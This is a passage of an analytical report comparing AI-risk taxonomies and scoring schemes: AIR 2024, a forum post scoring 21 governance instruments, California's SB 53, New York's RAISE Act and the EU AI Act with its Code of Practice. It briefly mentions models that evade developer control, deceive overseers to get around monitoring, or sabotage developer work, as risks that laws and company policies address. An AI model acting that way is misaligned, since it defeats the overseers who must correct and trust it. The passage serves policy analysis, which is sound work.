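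Much of the coders' work was deciding when two documents meant the same thing. OpenAI's policy forbade tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it. Google's policy for its Gemma models forbade practising law, medicine, accounting or finance without a licence. The coders recorded legal, medical and financial advice as risks that both policies share, and added accounting and government services, which only Google mentioned. They grouped these five risks under "advice in heavily regulated industries", one of 45 mid-level categories. The full list sorts 314 specific risks into these 45 categories, which fall under 16 broader headings and then four broader ones. The coders did not use language models because they feared a model would invent things.

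This reverses AGORA's procedure, in which annotators start from a fixed list and may find that a code fits no document. AIR 2024 includes a risk only if it appears in some document. In the notation used earlier, $\sum_i x_{ij} \geq 1$ for every risk $j$, so no column can be empty. When Claude found no federal document on AI welfare, the zero was visible because the MIT list includes that risk. A list built from the same federal documents would leave it out, and readers would not notice the omission.

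AIR 2024 can still show where one document covers a risk that another omits. For example, the executive order names harm to workers, such as undue surveillance, and none of the company policies do. But AIR 2024 can't reveal a risk that every document ignores. The MIT collection is less likely to miss such risks because it combines many lists, including AIR 2024 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Updates*, 2024).

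The choice of documents therefore matters even more here than in AGORA. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues left out responsible scaling policies, in which companies say how a model's dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, would affect its release. This was reasonable, because they wanted prohibitions they could compare with binding law, but it excluded the company documents most concerned with catastrophe.

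### Where each risk sits

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a safety test for language models based on this taxonomy and lists all 314 risks. The table shows where the main ones are.

| Subject | Broad heading | Specific risks |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Legal and rights | 72 |
| Content safety, apart from weapons and war | Content safety | 71 |
| Discrimination | Legal and rights | 60 |
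| Cyberattacks | System and operational | 12 |
| "Disrupting social order" (China only) | Societal | 12 |
| Unsafe operation of autonomous systems | System and operational | 11 |
| Weapons | Content safety | 6 |
| Military and warfare | Content safety | 2 |
| AI escaping human control | None | 0 |

The six weapons entries are guns, explosives, and biological, nuclear, chemical and radiological weapons. Only the last four clearly concern mass casualties. All six are listed under content safety, a broad group that also includes vulgarity and pornography, presumably because a chatbot would help with a weapon by producing text.

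The list has no category for loss of control. The closest one covers AI that unsafely runs things like power grids, nuclear facilities and life support, which has more to do with where people use AI than with AI that resists its developers. Another entry, "control override", refers to safety and privacy filters. The list also has no separate category for reliability.

At least two of the 24 documents the coders read mention loss of control, though the list drawn from them leaves it out. The executive order's definition of powerful "dual-use" models included the ability to evade human control through deception, and the AI Act's recitals on systemic risk also mention problems of control. The coders may have put these passages in another category, or passed over them because they were looking for forbidden uses. A company's list of things customers mustn't do, such as building a bomb, can't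 include a model's own disobedience.

### Fine and coarse categories

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues found eight kinds of privacy violation, such as unauthorized collection or disclosure, and nine kinds of data, such as health records or location. They counted every combination as a specific risk, which gives privacy 72 entries. They counted discrimination risks the same way, combining three activities with 20 protected characteristics.

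Simply adding the lists together would give privacy 17 entries and discrimination 23. The taxonomy would shrink from 314 risks to 222, and content safety would rise from 25% of the entries to 36%, without any change to the documents.

The shares also depend on the level at which one counts. In this table, content safety includes weapons.

| Subject | Of 16 headings | Of 45 categories | Of 314 specific risks |
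|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 5 (31%) | 17 (38%) | 79 (25%) |
| Privacy | 1 (6%) | 2 (4%) | 72 (23%) |
| Discrimination | 1 (6%) | 2 (4%) | 60 (19%) |
| Cyberattacks | 1 (6%) | 3 (7%) | 12 (4%) |
| Weapons | – | 1 (2%) | 6 (2%) |

Content has so many entries because people who write content rules tend to list examples. Harassment has 11 entries, including trolling, insults and cursing, and hate speech has 20, one for each characteristic that might make someone a target, while nuclear weapons have one. A policy that forbids hate speech and names all 20 characteristics would match 20 specific risks, and a policy that forbids any help with nuclear weapons would match one, so the first would look more thorough only because its ban takes more words to spell out.

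Splitting the weapons entries would reverse this. Six weapons at five stages each (design, materials, production, transport and use) would give 30 risks, and weapons would look well covered. The number of entries therefore measures how finely people have described a subject, not how many rules address it or how strict those rules are.

Counting categories can mislead people about safety tests as well as laws. Zeng, Yang and colleagues checked how many of the 45 categories three existing tests cover. SALAD-Bench, which merges eight other tests, covers 32. HarmBench covers 12, the fewest of the three, so it looks the least complete by this measure, even though they note its "unique focus on catastrophic risks".

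### What the three governments covered

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues compare governments at the level of the 45 categories, where the multiplied lists do less damage.

| | Documents | Categories covered | Distinctive concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 | 23 | AI that exploits people's age, disability or poverty |
| US | 1 | 16 or 20 | Harm to workers |
| China | 5 | 23 | Threats to social order |

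The EU's 23 risk categories include some that appear only in recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's aims. AGORA's annotators would skip those. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues find only 7 categories when they count just the risks that come with mandatory requirements in the AI Act. Part of the drop may come from excluding the GDPR, which is binding and covers privacy and automated decisions. Even so, the AI Act evidently discusses many more risks than it regulates under its "high-risk" and "unacceptable" tiers.

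The Chinese documents are the most detailed. The measures on generative AI alone cover 20 categories, and an accompanying set of security requirements lists 31 risks that companies must reduce in training data and output. Twelve specific risks appear only in Chinese documents and Chinese companies' policies, including "subverting state power" and "promoting feudal superstitions". Zeng, Klyman and colleagues say that making companies avoid some of these amounts to censorship, but a count of categories includes them as covered risks in the same way as biological weapons.

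The paper gives two figures for the US, 20 in a caption and 16 in the text. The larger one may be right, because the text's list of the broad headings the order covers leaves out three that the paper's later comparison with the EU and China seems to require. The list also omits hate speech, self-harm, political uses, defamation and security, the last of which is odd for an order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. One executive order is also a weak basis for describing American law, since it excludes laws passed by Congress and the states.

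The number of shared categories is uncertain as well. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues say that all three governments cover seven, but then name ten. *AIR-BENCH 2024* also says seven and names six subjects. Those six appear in both lists:

- automated decision-making
- unsafe operation of autonomous systems
- advice in regulated industries
- misrepresentation, such as bots that pose as people
- privacy
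- discrimination

Neither list includes weapons or cyberattacks, so in 2023 and 2024 the three governments' rules overlapped mainly on everyday harms, at least as these coders read them. Compared with the US federal counts, this result better fits the fear that law neglects catastrophic risk. But the US counts included many defence provisions, and AIR 2024 used no defence legislation.

### Where companies went further

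Company policies covered more risks than the law did. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the 45 categories, while EU and Chinese rules each covered 51%. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues give self-harm as an example of a risk that companies mention but government rules often don't specify. Every company's policies covered privacy, harassment and illegal activity. More than ten of the 13 sets of policies mentioned each of the three kinds of cyberattack, but only six explicitly discussed unsafe autonomous operation.

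Company policies restrict how customers use a model, while a law on developers might require them to test the model or keep records. This difference casts doubt on the conclusion by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues that governments may have room to add requirements without burdening some companies. A developer that already forbids fraud would still have to pay for a new testing programme. And when people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer has no platform through which to enforce its policy.

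Like AGORA, AIR 2024 leaves out general laws, including those against threats and the sexual abuse of children. A count of named risks can also understate what a company's policy forbids. Mistral's policy had no specific rules on fraud, political manipulation or other societal risks, and relied on a general ban on illegal content that could forbid a great deal.

Companies can also remove risks from their lists. OpenAI's 2024 policy dropped the category for military uses and warfare that was in its 2023 policy. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues suggest this may reflect a change of focus or legal strategy, and warn that the range of risks a policy covers doesn't measure how hard a company works on safety.

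### What has changed since 2024

The American column is now out of date. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order on its first day, in January 2025, as *Comparing Apples to Oranges* recounts, and issued another on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. A list built from rules can lose a risk when a rule is repealed. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues found harm to workers only in Biden's order. If they rebuilt the taxonomy without it, and no newer document covered that risk, the category would disappear from the list instead of appearing as a gap in coverage.

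The EU's AI Act had not yet taken effect when it was tagged, and the code of practice for its rules on systemic risk had not been drafted.

China has moved towards addressing the risks that AIR 2024 barely records. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. It covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes three groups of risks: those inherent in the technology, those from its application, and "derivative" risks, meaning wider effects on society.

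The framework warns that terrorists could use AI systems to retrieve knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It proposes keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. The framework also addresses loss of control separately. It calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. China Daily quotes passages on AI systems that replicate themselves or compete with humans for control. These passages are much closer to what researchers mean by loss of control than anything in AIR 2024's 314 entries.

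Some of the countermeasures are weak. The framework lists the risks that criminals could use openly released models to train malicious ones, and that flaws in such models can spread to whatever people build on them. Its countermeasure is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, which does little to stop criminals from training malicious models.

The framework isn't binding, either. Sheehan and Singer say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs secondary. They don't expect that to change, but they think China will turn guidance into standards faster than the US does. Four months after the framework's first version, one of the two bodies published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version, the same body invited organizations to help write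 a standard for grading AI risks.

Similarly, the 2024 security requirements for generative AI, one of the Chinese documents in AIR 2024, now have a counterpart in a national standard of the same name, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard took effect on November 1, 2025.

Newer international comparisons sort the rules differently from AIR 2024, so they aren't simple updates of it. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* examines the EU, the US, China, Canada and Brazil on 11 features of legal design, such as sanctions and enforcement. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) covers more than 40 documents from the EU, US states, China, Japan and South Korea, but looks for overlapping controls and gaps in how organizations can carry them out. Both could help a company's lawyers, but neither is designed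 to count how many countries address biological weapons or loss of control.

Anyone doing a new count of that kind would have to decide whether to include Framework 2.0. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues chose government policies with at least some binding restrictions on generative AI, a standard that would exclude the framework. If they relaxed that standard, their count would show China explicitly covering both mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, even though Chinese developers would have no new legal duties.

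## 21 prominent instruments scored for provisions and enforcement

Franklin's scale from 0 to 3 distinguishes enforceable rules from guidance, which a count of topics does not. Franklin, who has worked for the UN World Food Programme for five years, posted the results to the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026.

Franklin chose 21 instruments for their prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to frontier AI (the most capable models). They include the EU AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act (a law on online platforms), NIST's risk framework and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a 2023 summit on AI safety. They also include three company policies on severe risks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Franklin scored each instrument on 29 risks in eight domains, giving 609 scores.

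| Score | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of the risk | Google DeepMind's framework on any economic or systemic risk |
| 1 | A mention in a preamble or list of principles | Anthropic's policy on one economic or systemic risk |
| 2 | Specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices | OpenAI's framework on security and conflict |
| 3 | Specific provisions backed by audits, penalties, licensing or oversight bodies | The EU AI Act's penalties for prohibited practices |

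Franklin's post gives the example for 3, and the example for 0 follows from a domain average of 0.0. The examples for 1 and 2 are likely, but they are inferred from averages. Anthropic's policy averages 0.3 on economic and systemic risks, which probably means that one risk scored 1 and the rest scored 0, since a domain contains only three or four risks on average. OpenAI's average on security and conflict is 2.0, and the simplest explanation is that every risk scored 2.

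### The results

The average of all 609 scores is 0.64, below the score for a bare mention. The table gives the average for each domain and the scores of three instruments where Franklin's post reports them.

| Domain | All 21 instruments | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Governance and institutional | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.0 | – |
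| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 | – | – | – |
| Information and epistemic | 0.62 | – | – | – |
| Operational and infrastructure | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Human and societal | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 | – |

Catastrophic risks fall mainly under alignment, security and long-term risk, and all three domains score above the overall average. "Systemic" in the last row refers to the economy and doesn't carry the EU's special meaning. No domain is named for privacy or bias, so we can't tell from these averages whether catastrophic risks score higher than either.

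Franklin also reports that 58% of scores are 0, 30% are 1, 10% are 2 and 2% are 3, and that almost all the 3s are in the two EU laws. These are percentages of the 168 combinations of an instrument and a domain, not of the 609 individual scores, so the 2% is three or four combinations.

Each combination covers several risks, so Franklin presumably averaged the scores and rounded to a whole number. If so, the rounding hides some real provisions. The EU AI Act's 1.3 on alignment would round to 1, which Franklin labels "mentioned only". But an average above 1 means the Act scored at least 2 on some risk. Franklin's conclusion that AI governance mostly consists of "acknowledgement without action" is too harsh in this case, and perhaps in others.

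Some of the figures also contradict each other. Franklin says no company policy scores 3 on any risk, but scores of 2 or less can't average 2.3. Franklin also calls 2.3 the highest score in the matrix, in which case no domain average could have rounded to 3.

A company policy may have scored a 3 because the rubric accepts "audits" and "oversight bodies" as enforcement without requiring that a government run them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures, and for quarterly reports to the board on possible breaches. A scorer could reasonably count that as enforcement, though it is much weaker than a regulator's power to impose fines. Even if Franklin capped company policies at 2, Anthropic's would still score higher than the EU AI Act on alignment.

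### Why a voluntary policy outscores the EU AI Act

Anthropic's policy deals specifically and in detail with catastrophic risk. The July 2026 version covers, among other dangers, models that could help someone with a basic science education make a biological or chemical weapon. For these models, Anthropic promises filters on dangerous requests and answers, access controls, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. For models that might sabotage their developer's work, Anthropic promises to publish reports on the models' abilities and tendencies and on how staff monitor them. The EU AI Act also has provisions on systemic risk, but it must cover other matters too, such as hiring software.

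The scale also favours this kind of document because a detailed voluntary measure earns two of the three available points. Suppose a domain has three risks. A law that has an enforceable rule on one, mentions another and omits the third would average 1.3. A policy with detailed voluntary measures on all three would average 2, although nobody could make the company keep to them. If voluntary measures earned one point instead, the law would score higher. The comparison therefore depends on how much credit voluntary measures should get, and Franklin's rubric gives no reason for its choice of two points.

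The rubric also gives firm and loose promises the same score. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The research organization GovAI says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The new promise is weaker than the old one, but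 both versions of the policy would score 2 under Franklin's rubric, or 3 if internal oversight counts as enforcement.

Franklin concludes that companies address the risks that suit their commercial interests and neglect those they contribute to, such as unemployment and market concentration. The published scores only partly support this. Anthropic's 0.3 on economic risks matches the average for all 21 instruments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both score above average on governance risks, which include regulatory capture and the concentration of AI development in a few companies. Only Google DeepMind's zero on economic risks looks clearly worse than what governments have done.

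Even that zero applies to only one of the company's documents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and misalignment together with AI that speeds up AI research, and it refers to Google's other practices for other risks. Anthropic similarly points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. A company's usage policy is unlikely to restrain its own market power, so Franklin may still be right about concentration, but the scores don't establish a motive.

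Franklin's other explanation, that organizations write rules for problems they already have the tools to handle, is more convincing. AI companies already test their models and publish the results, so they can fairly easily turn this work into a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies and finds shared elements, including thresholds at which a model's abilities would call for new safeguards. Protecting people from unemployment would take labour ministries, schools and welfare systems, which no AI company controls. Hung and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the US federal counts.

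### How the choice of instruments affects the averages

Franklin picked instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which favours alignment. Without Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies, the alignment average would fall from 1.04 to 0.91. Without all three company policies, the average for security and conflict would fall from 0.73 to 0.49. Much of the apparent attention to these subjects therefore comes from a few companies' promises. In the broader collection of US federal documents, only 6% mention AI that pursues its own goals.

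The averages also give every instrument equal weight, whether it is an EU-wide statute or a non-binding declaration. If governments issued ten more declarations that averaged 0.3, the overall average would drop from 0.64 to 0.53, even though no existing protection had become weaker. For someone who wants to know what protects people in a particular country, the strongest rule in force there would be more useful than an average over all 21 instruments.

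Specialized laws score low for a similar reason. A law that dealt only with biological weapons and imposed severe penalties would score 3 on one risk and 0 on the other 28, for an average of 0.10, while a declaration that named all 29 risks but did nothing about them would average 1. The domain scores reduce this problem but don't remove it, since a law on one kind of attack would still score 0 on the other security risks.

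The shortage of 3s partly reflects the selection too. Voluntary documents usually have no enforcement, so the more of them Franklin included, the fewer 3s were possible. If only five of the 21 instruments were binding, for example, the share of 3s could hardly exceed 24%, even if those five scored 3 every time. The 2% figure fairly describes this sample, but it can't show how often AI laws in general include enforcement.

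Eleven of the 29 risks on Franklin's list have almost no coverage, but some of these, including "macroprudential AI regulation", "capability atrophy safeguards" and "crisis coordination mechanisms", are remedies rather than risks. A government that retrained workers who lost their jobs to AI might not raise its score on macroprudential regulation, which means rules to keep a whole economy or financial system stable. Franklin also says in the post that crisis coordination doesn't fit any existing category in the matrix.

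Monitoring for deceptive alignment, where an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, is also among the eleven. Yet Anthropic's policy recommends that developers monitor their models and gather evidence that the models don't tend to deceive people. The average can be close to zero even when a few instruments include such measures. If two company policies scored 2 and the other 19 instruments scored 0, the average would be 0.19.

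### Franklin's defence of the scoring

Franklin expected complaints that the scores are too low. The rubric gives credit for what instruments "mandate, not what they imply", so hopeful language in a preamble gets at most 1, and Franklin would "rather undercount coverage than overcount it". Franklin accepts that four scores can't capture how well a provision is drafted, but thinks they are enough to show broad patterns. A 3 indicates an attempt at enforcement, whether or not it succeeds, so it isn't meant as praise.

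A cautious rule makes sense if the worry is that governments and companies get credit for rhetoric. But Franklin applies the rule unevenly, since "recommended practices" earn a 2 even though they mandate nothing. As a result, the rule lowers the scores of declarations much more than those of detailed voluntary policies.

The post names one author and mentions no second coder, so we don't know how often another reader would agree with the scores. Many of them must depend on whether a sentence counts as a mention or a provision, and careful readers could easily disagree about that. If a second reader raised one score in ten by a point, the overall average would rise from 0.64 to 0.74. That would still be low, but the order of neighbouring domains could change, since only 0.05 separates long-term risk from information risk. The share of 3s is more sensitive to rescoring, because changing two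 combinations could halve it.

Franklin's scores are easier to check than scores in a bare table. The interactive matrix accompanying the post shows the excerpts behind each score, and Franklin published the reasoning and asked readers to challenge it. Nobody had replied in the comments by late June 2026. Franklin also promised a longer working paper with the full methodology.

### Company policies revised since April 2026

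All three companies have since revised their policies or announced a rewrite. Franklin doesn't say in the post which versions were scored, so the table lists those in force on April 15, 2026, when the post was published.

| Company | In force on April 15 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.1 | Versions 3.2 (April 29), 3.3 (May 26) and 3.4 (July 8) |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 (April 17) |
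| OpenAI | Version 2 | Rewrite announced on August 18 |

Anthropic's April revision let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The next two revisions changed the thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates research. The July version also narrowed access to the unredacted risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The trust's new powers slightly strengthen the case for a score of 3, but the other changes would probably not change the scores.

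Google DeepMind published its revision two days after Franklin's post, adding lower thresholds for significant risks that could appear before a model reaches the most dangerous levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomes that change but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. The new version still has no section on economic risks, so its score of zero in that category should not change.

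OpenAI last updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) exactly a year before Franklin's post. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is now rewriting the framework. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI still used it to classify its Astra model as the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

Voluntary policies are also becoming harder to separate from law. GovAI notes that company policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, although Franklin says nothing connects such policies to public oversight. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic likewise handles its duties under SB 53 in separate documents. Rescoring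 only the companies' best-known policies would therefore miss the documents they wrote to comply with the law.

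## Laws written for catastrophic and systemic risk, coded by hand

SB 53, the RAISE Act and parts of the EU AI Act turn some promises companies had made in their safety policies into legal duties. Legislators wrote these rules specifically for catastrophic or systemic risk, so they are a good test of AGORA's codes and the MIT subdomains.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, with effect from January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will help cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model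 does one of the following:

- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

This leaves out some harms that many people would call catastrophic. Suppose a medical chatbot's bad advice seriously injured 1,000 people, one at a time. The total would be 20 times the threshold, but no single incident would reach it, and bad advice isn't on the list. The law also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in share value. Even so, its thresholds are far lower than the million deaths or $100 billion in Saeri and colleagues' survey.

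The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Any later training of the same model counts towards the total. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From January 2027, a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update these definitions.

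A large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework explains, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

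All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of critical incident involve actual harm. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation for reporting a serious danger.

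These requirements don't set a minimum standard of safety. A company chooses its own thresholds and may loosen them if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any large developer, defined as one with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the section on penalties doesn't cover them.

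### New York's RAISE Act, before and after its amendment

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment replaced the definition of "critical harm" with California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the threshold of 100 serious injuries that Hayden gives is out of date. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

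The table compares the original text, as reproduced by AGORA, with the amended text from the New York State Senate.

| | Signed in December 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Loss of control | Something developers must test for | One of three kinds of catastrophic conduct |
| Main test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Revenue over $500 million |
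| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if it creates "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No such ban |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

The amended law defines catastrophe more broadly than the original, counting smaller incidents and adding loss of control as a separate danger. But the amendment also removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A coder who recorded only which risks the law mentions might add a tag, and would miss that the law had become weaker.

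In April 2026, AGORA's summary of the law still described the ban. Anyone who recoded the archive from that summary would have scored a version of the law that New York had already replaced.

New York's law is still stricter than California's in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days, and penalties for repeat violations are higher. An office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law and can write further rules. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the safety of its models.

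### The EU's duties and its Code of Practice

Under the definition given with the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the products that other companies build on a model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

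This definition covers harms that the American ones don't. If a widely used model discriminated against millions of people, the EU could treat that as a systemic risk to fundamental rights, but it wouldn't be a catastrophic risk in California or New York. The EU's rules also apply to more models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue for developers.

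Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 has required companies that provide these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The companies must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect each model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

Weapons and loss of control are covered in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), but Article 55 itself doesn't mention them. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples, as summarized by ALLAI (2025), range from major accidents to harm to democratic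 processes.

For each risk, a signatory describes scenarios in which the harm could happen, gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates the risk. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must complete this process before it puts the model on the market. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk, and give an unredacted copy of its framework to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these rules.

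The American laws don't require a company to decide that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. The Code lets each company write and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories with equally dangerous models could reach different decisions.

Fines can be much larger in the EU. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

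The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the changes include later dates for rules on "high-risk" systems, two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the AI Office. The delay doesn't affect the duties in Article 55, which already applied, because high-risk systems are a separate category that includes hiring software.

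### Coding the laws twice

The two tables below show these laws coded by hand, first with AGORA's risk and harm tags and then with the MIT subdomains. The labels are illustrative. They do not come from AGORA's annotators or MIT's language model, and another reader could reasonably change several of them. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act share a column because they use the same wording on catastrophic risk.

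| AGORA code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 and the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes: "death of, or serious injury to" | Yes: "public health, safety, public security" |
| Security | Yes: "secure unreleased model weights" | Yes: "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" |
| Transparency | Yes: "clearly and conspicuously publish" | Arguable: "report, without undue delay", but to officials |
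| Reliability | Arguable: "evading the control" | No |
| Bias; privacy | No | No |
| Harm to health or safety | Yes: "serious injury" | Yes: "negative effects on public health" |
| Financial loss | Yes: "extortion, or theft" | Arguable: "impact on the Union market" |
| Harm to infrastructure | Arguable: "damage to, or loss of, property" | Arguable: "physical infrastructure of the model" |
| Violation of rights or liberties | No | Yes: "fundamental rights" |

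The passages that make the state laws unusual receive only general tags. The transparency tag fits well, but it describes how the laws work rather than the danger they address.

The MIT subdomains do better. The scores below run from 1 (no mention) to 3 (detailed measures).

| MIT subdomain | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Article 55 alone | Article 55 with the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3: "radiological, or nuclear weapon" | 1 | 3: "cyber offense risk" |
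| Dangerous capabilities | 3: "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | 2: "high-impact capabilities" | 3: "materially changed capabilities" |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 3: "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | 1 | 3: "loss of control risk" |
| Attacks on AI systems | 2: "unauthorized modification or transfer" | 2: "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | 3: "safety and/or security mitigations" |
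| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 2: "theft by false pretense" | 1 | 3: "harmful manipulation" |

This table at least shows that the state laws deal with weapons and misbehaving models, and a drone-safety law would look quite different in it. The categories still don't fit the laws perfectly. Slattery and colleagues define one subdomain as AI pursuing goals "in conflict with human goals or values", while the only test in the state laws is whether a model evades control, which it could do because of a software fault, without any goal of its own. A strict coder might therefore give the state laws a 2 for that subdomain.

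The EU's scores depend heavily on which documents are in the corpus. None of Article 55's five scores is above 2, and the Code raises all five to 3. A researcher who collected the Act but not the Code would conclude that the EU does little about weapons or loss of control. MIT's model might still give the Act a 2 for a mention in its recitals, but AGORA would not tag it for that.

Both versions of the RAISE Act would probably score 3 for weapons and dangerous capabilities, with or without the ban on releasing dangerous models.

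SB 53 also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". This wording could mislead a coder. The MIT AI Risk Repository warns that MIT's model tends to over-report coverage, so the model might code "equitable" as a mention of discrimination and "sustainable" as a mention of environmental harm. The RAISE Act has no such section, so two laws with nearly the same duties on catastrophic risk could end up with different totals.

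As a rough comparison, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *EU AI Act* (2024) lists AGORA's published tags for the whole Act: nine risk factors, seven harms and 32 governance strategies. A second annotator has yet to validate them. In the illustration, Article 55 and its definition receive at most three risk-factor tags and four harm tags, so the other tags must come from elsewhere in the Act.

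The tags that apply to Article 55 probably apply to other parts of the Act too, because the rules on high-risk systems also deal with safety, cybersecurity, health and fundamental rights. The Act's list of risk and harm tags might be the same if the EU had never adopted its duties on systemic risk.

Another way to find laws like these is to use a ready-made chart in MIT's map that selects enacted documents mentioning a "compute threshold". This is a rule that depends on how much computing power went into a model, and all three laws use one. The filter would miss a law on biological weapons that applied to models of every size, but it may work better than any harm tag for finding laws on the most capable models.

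### The same tag for a medical device

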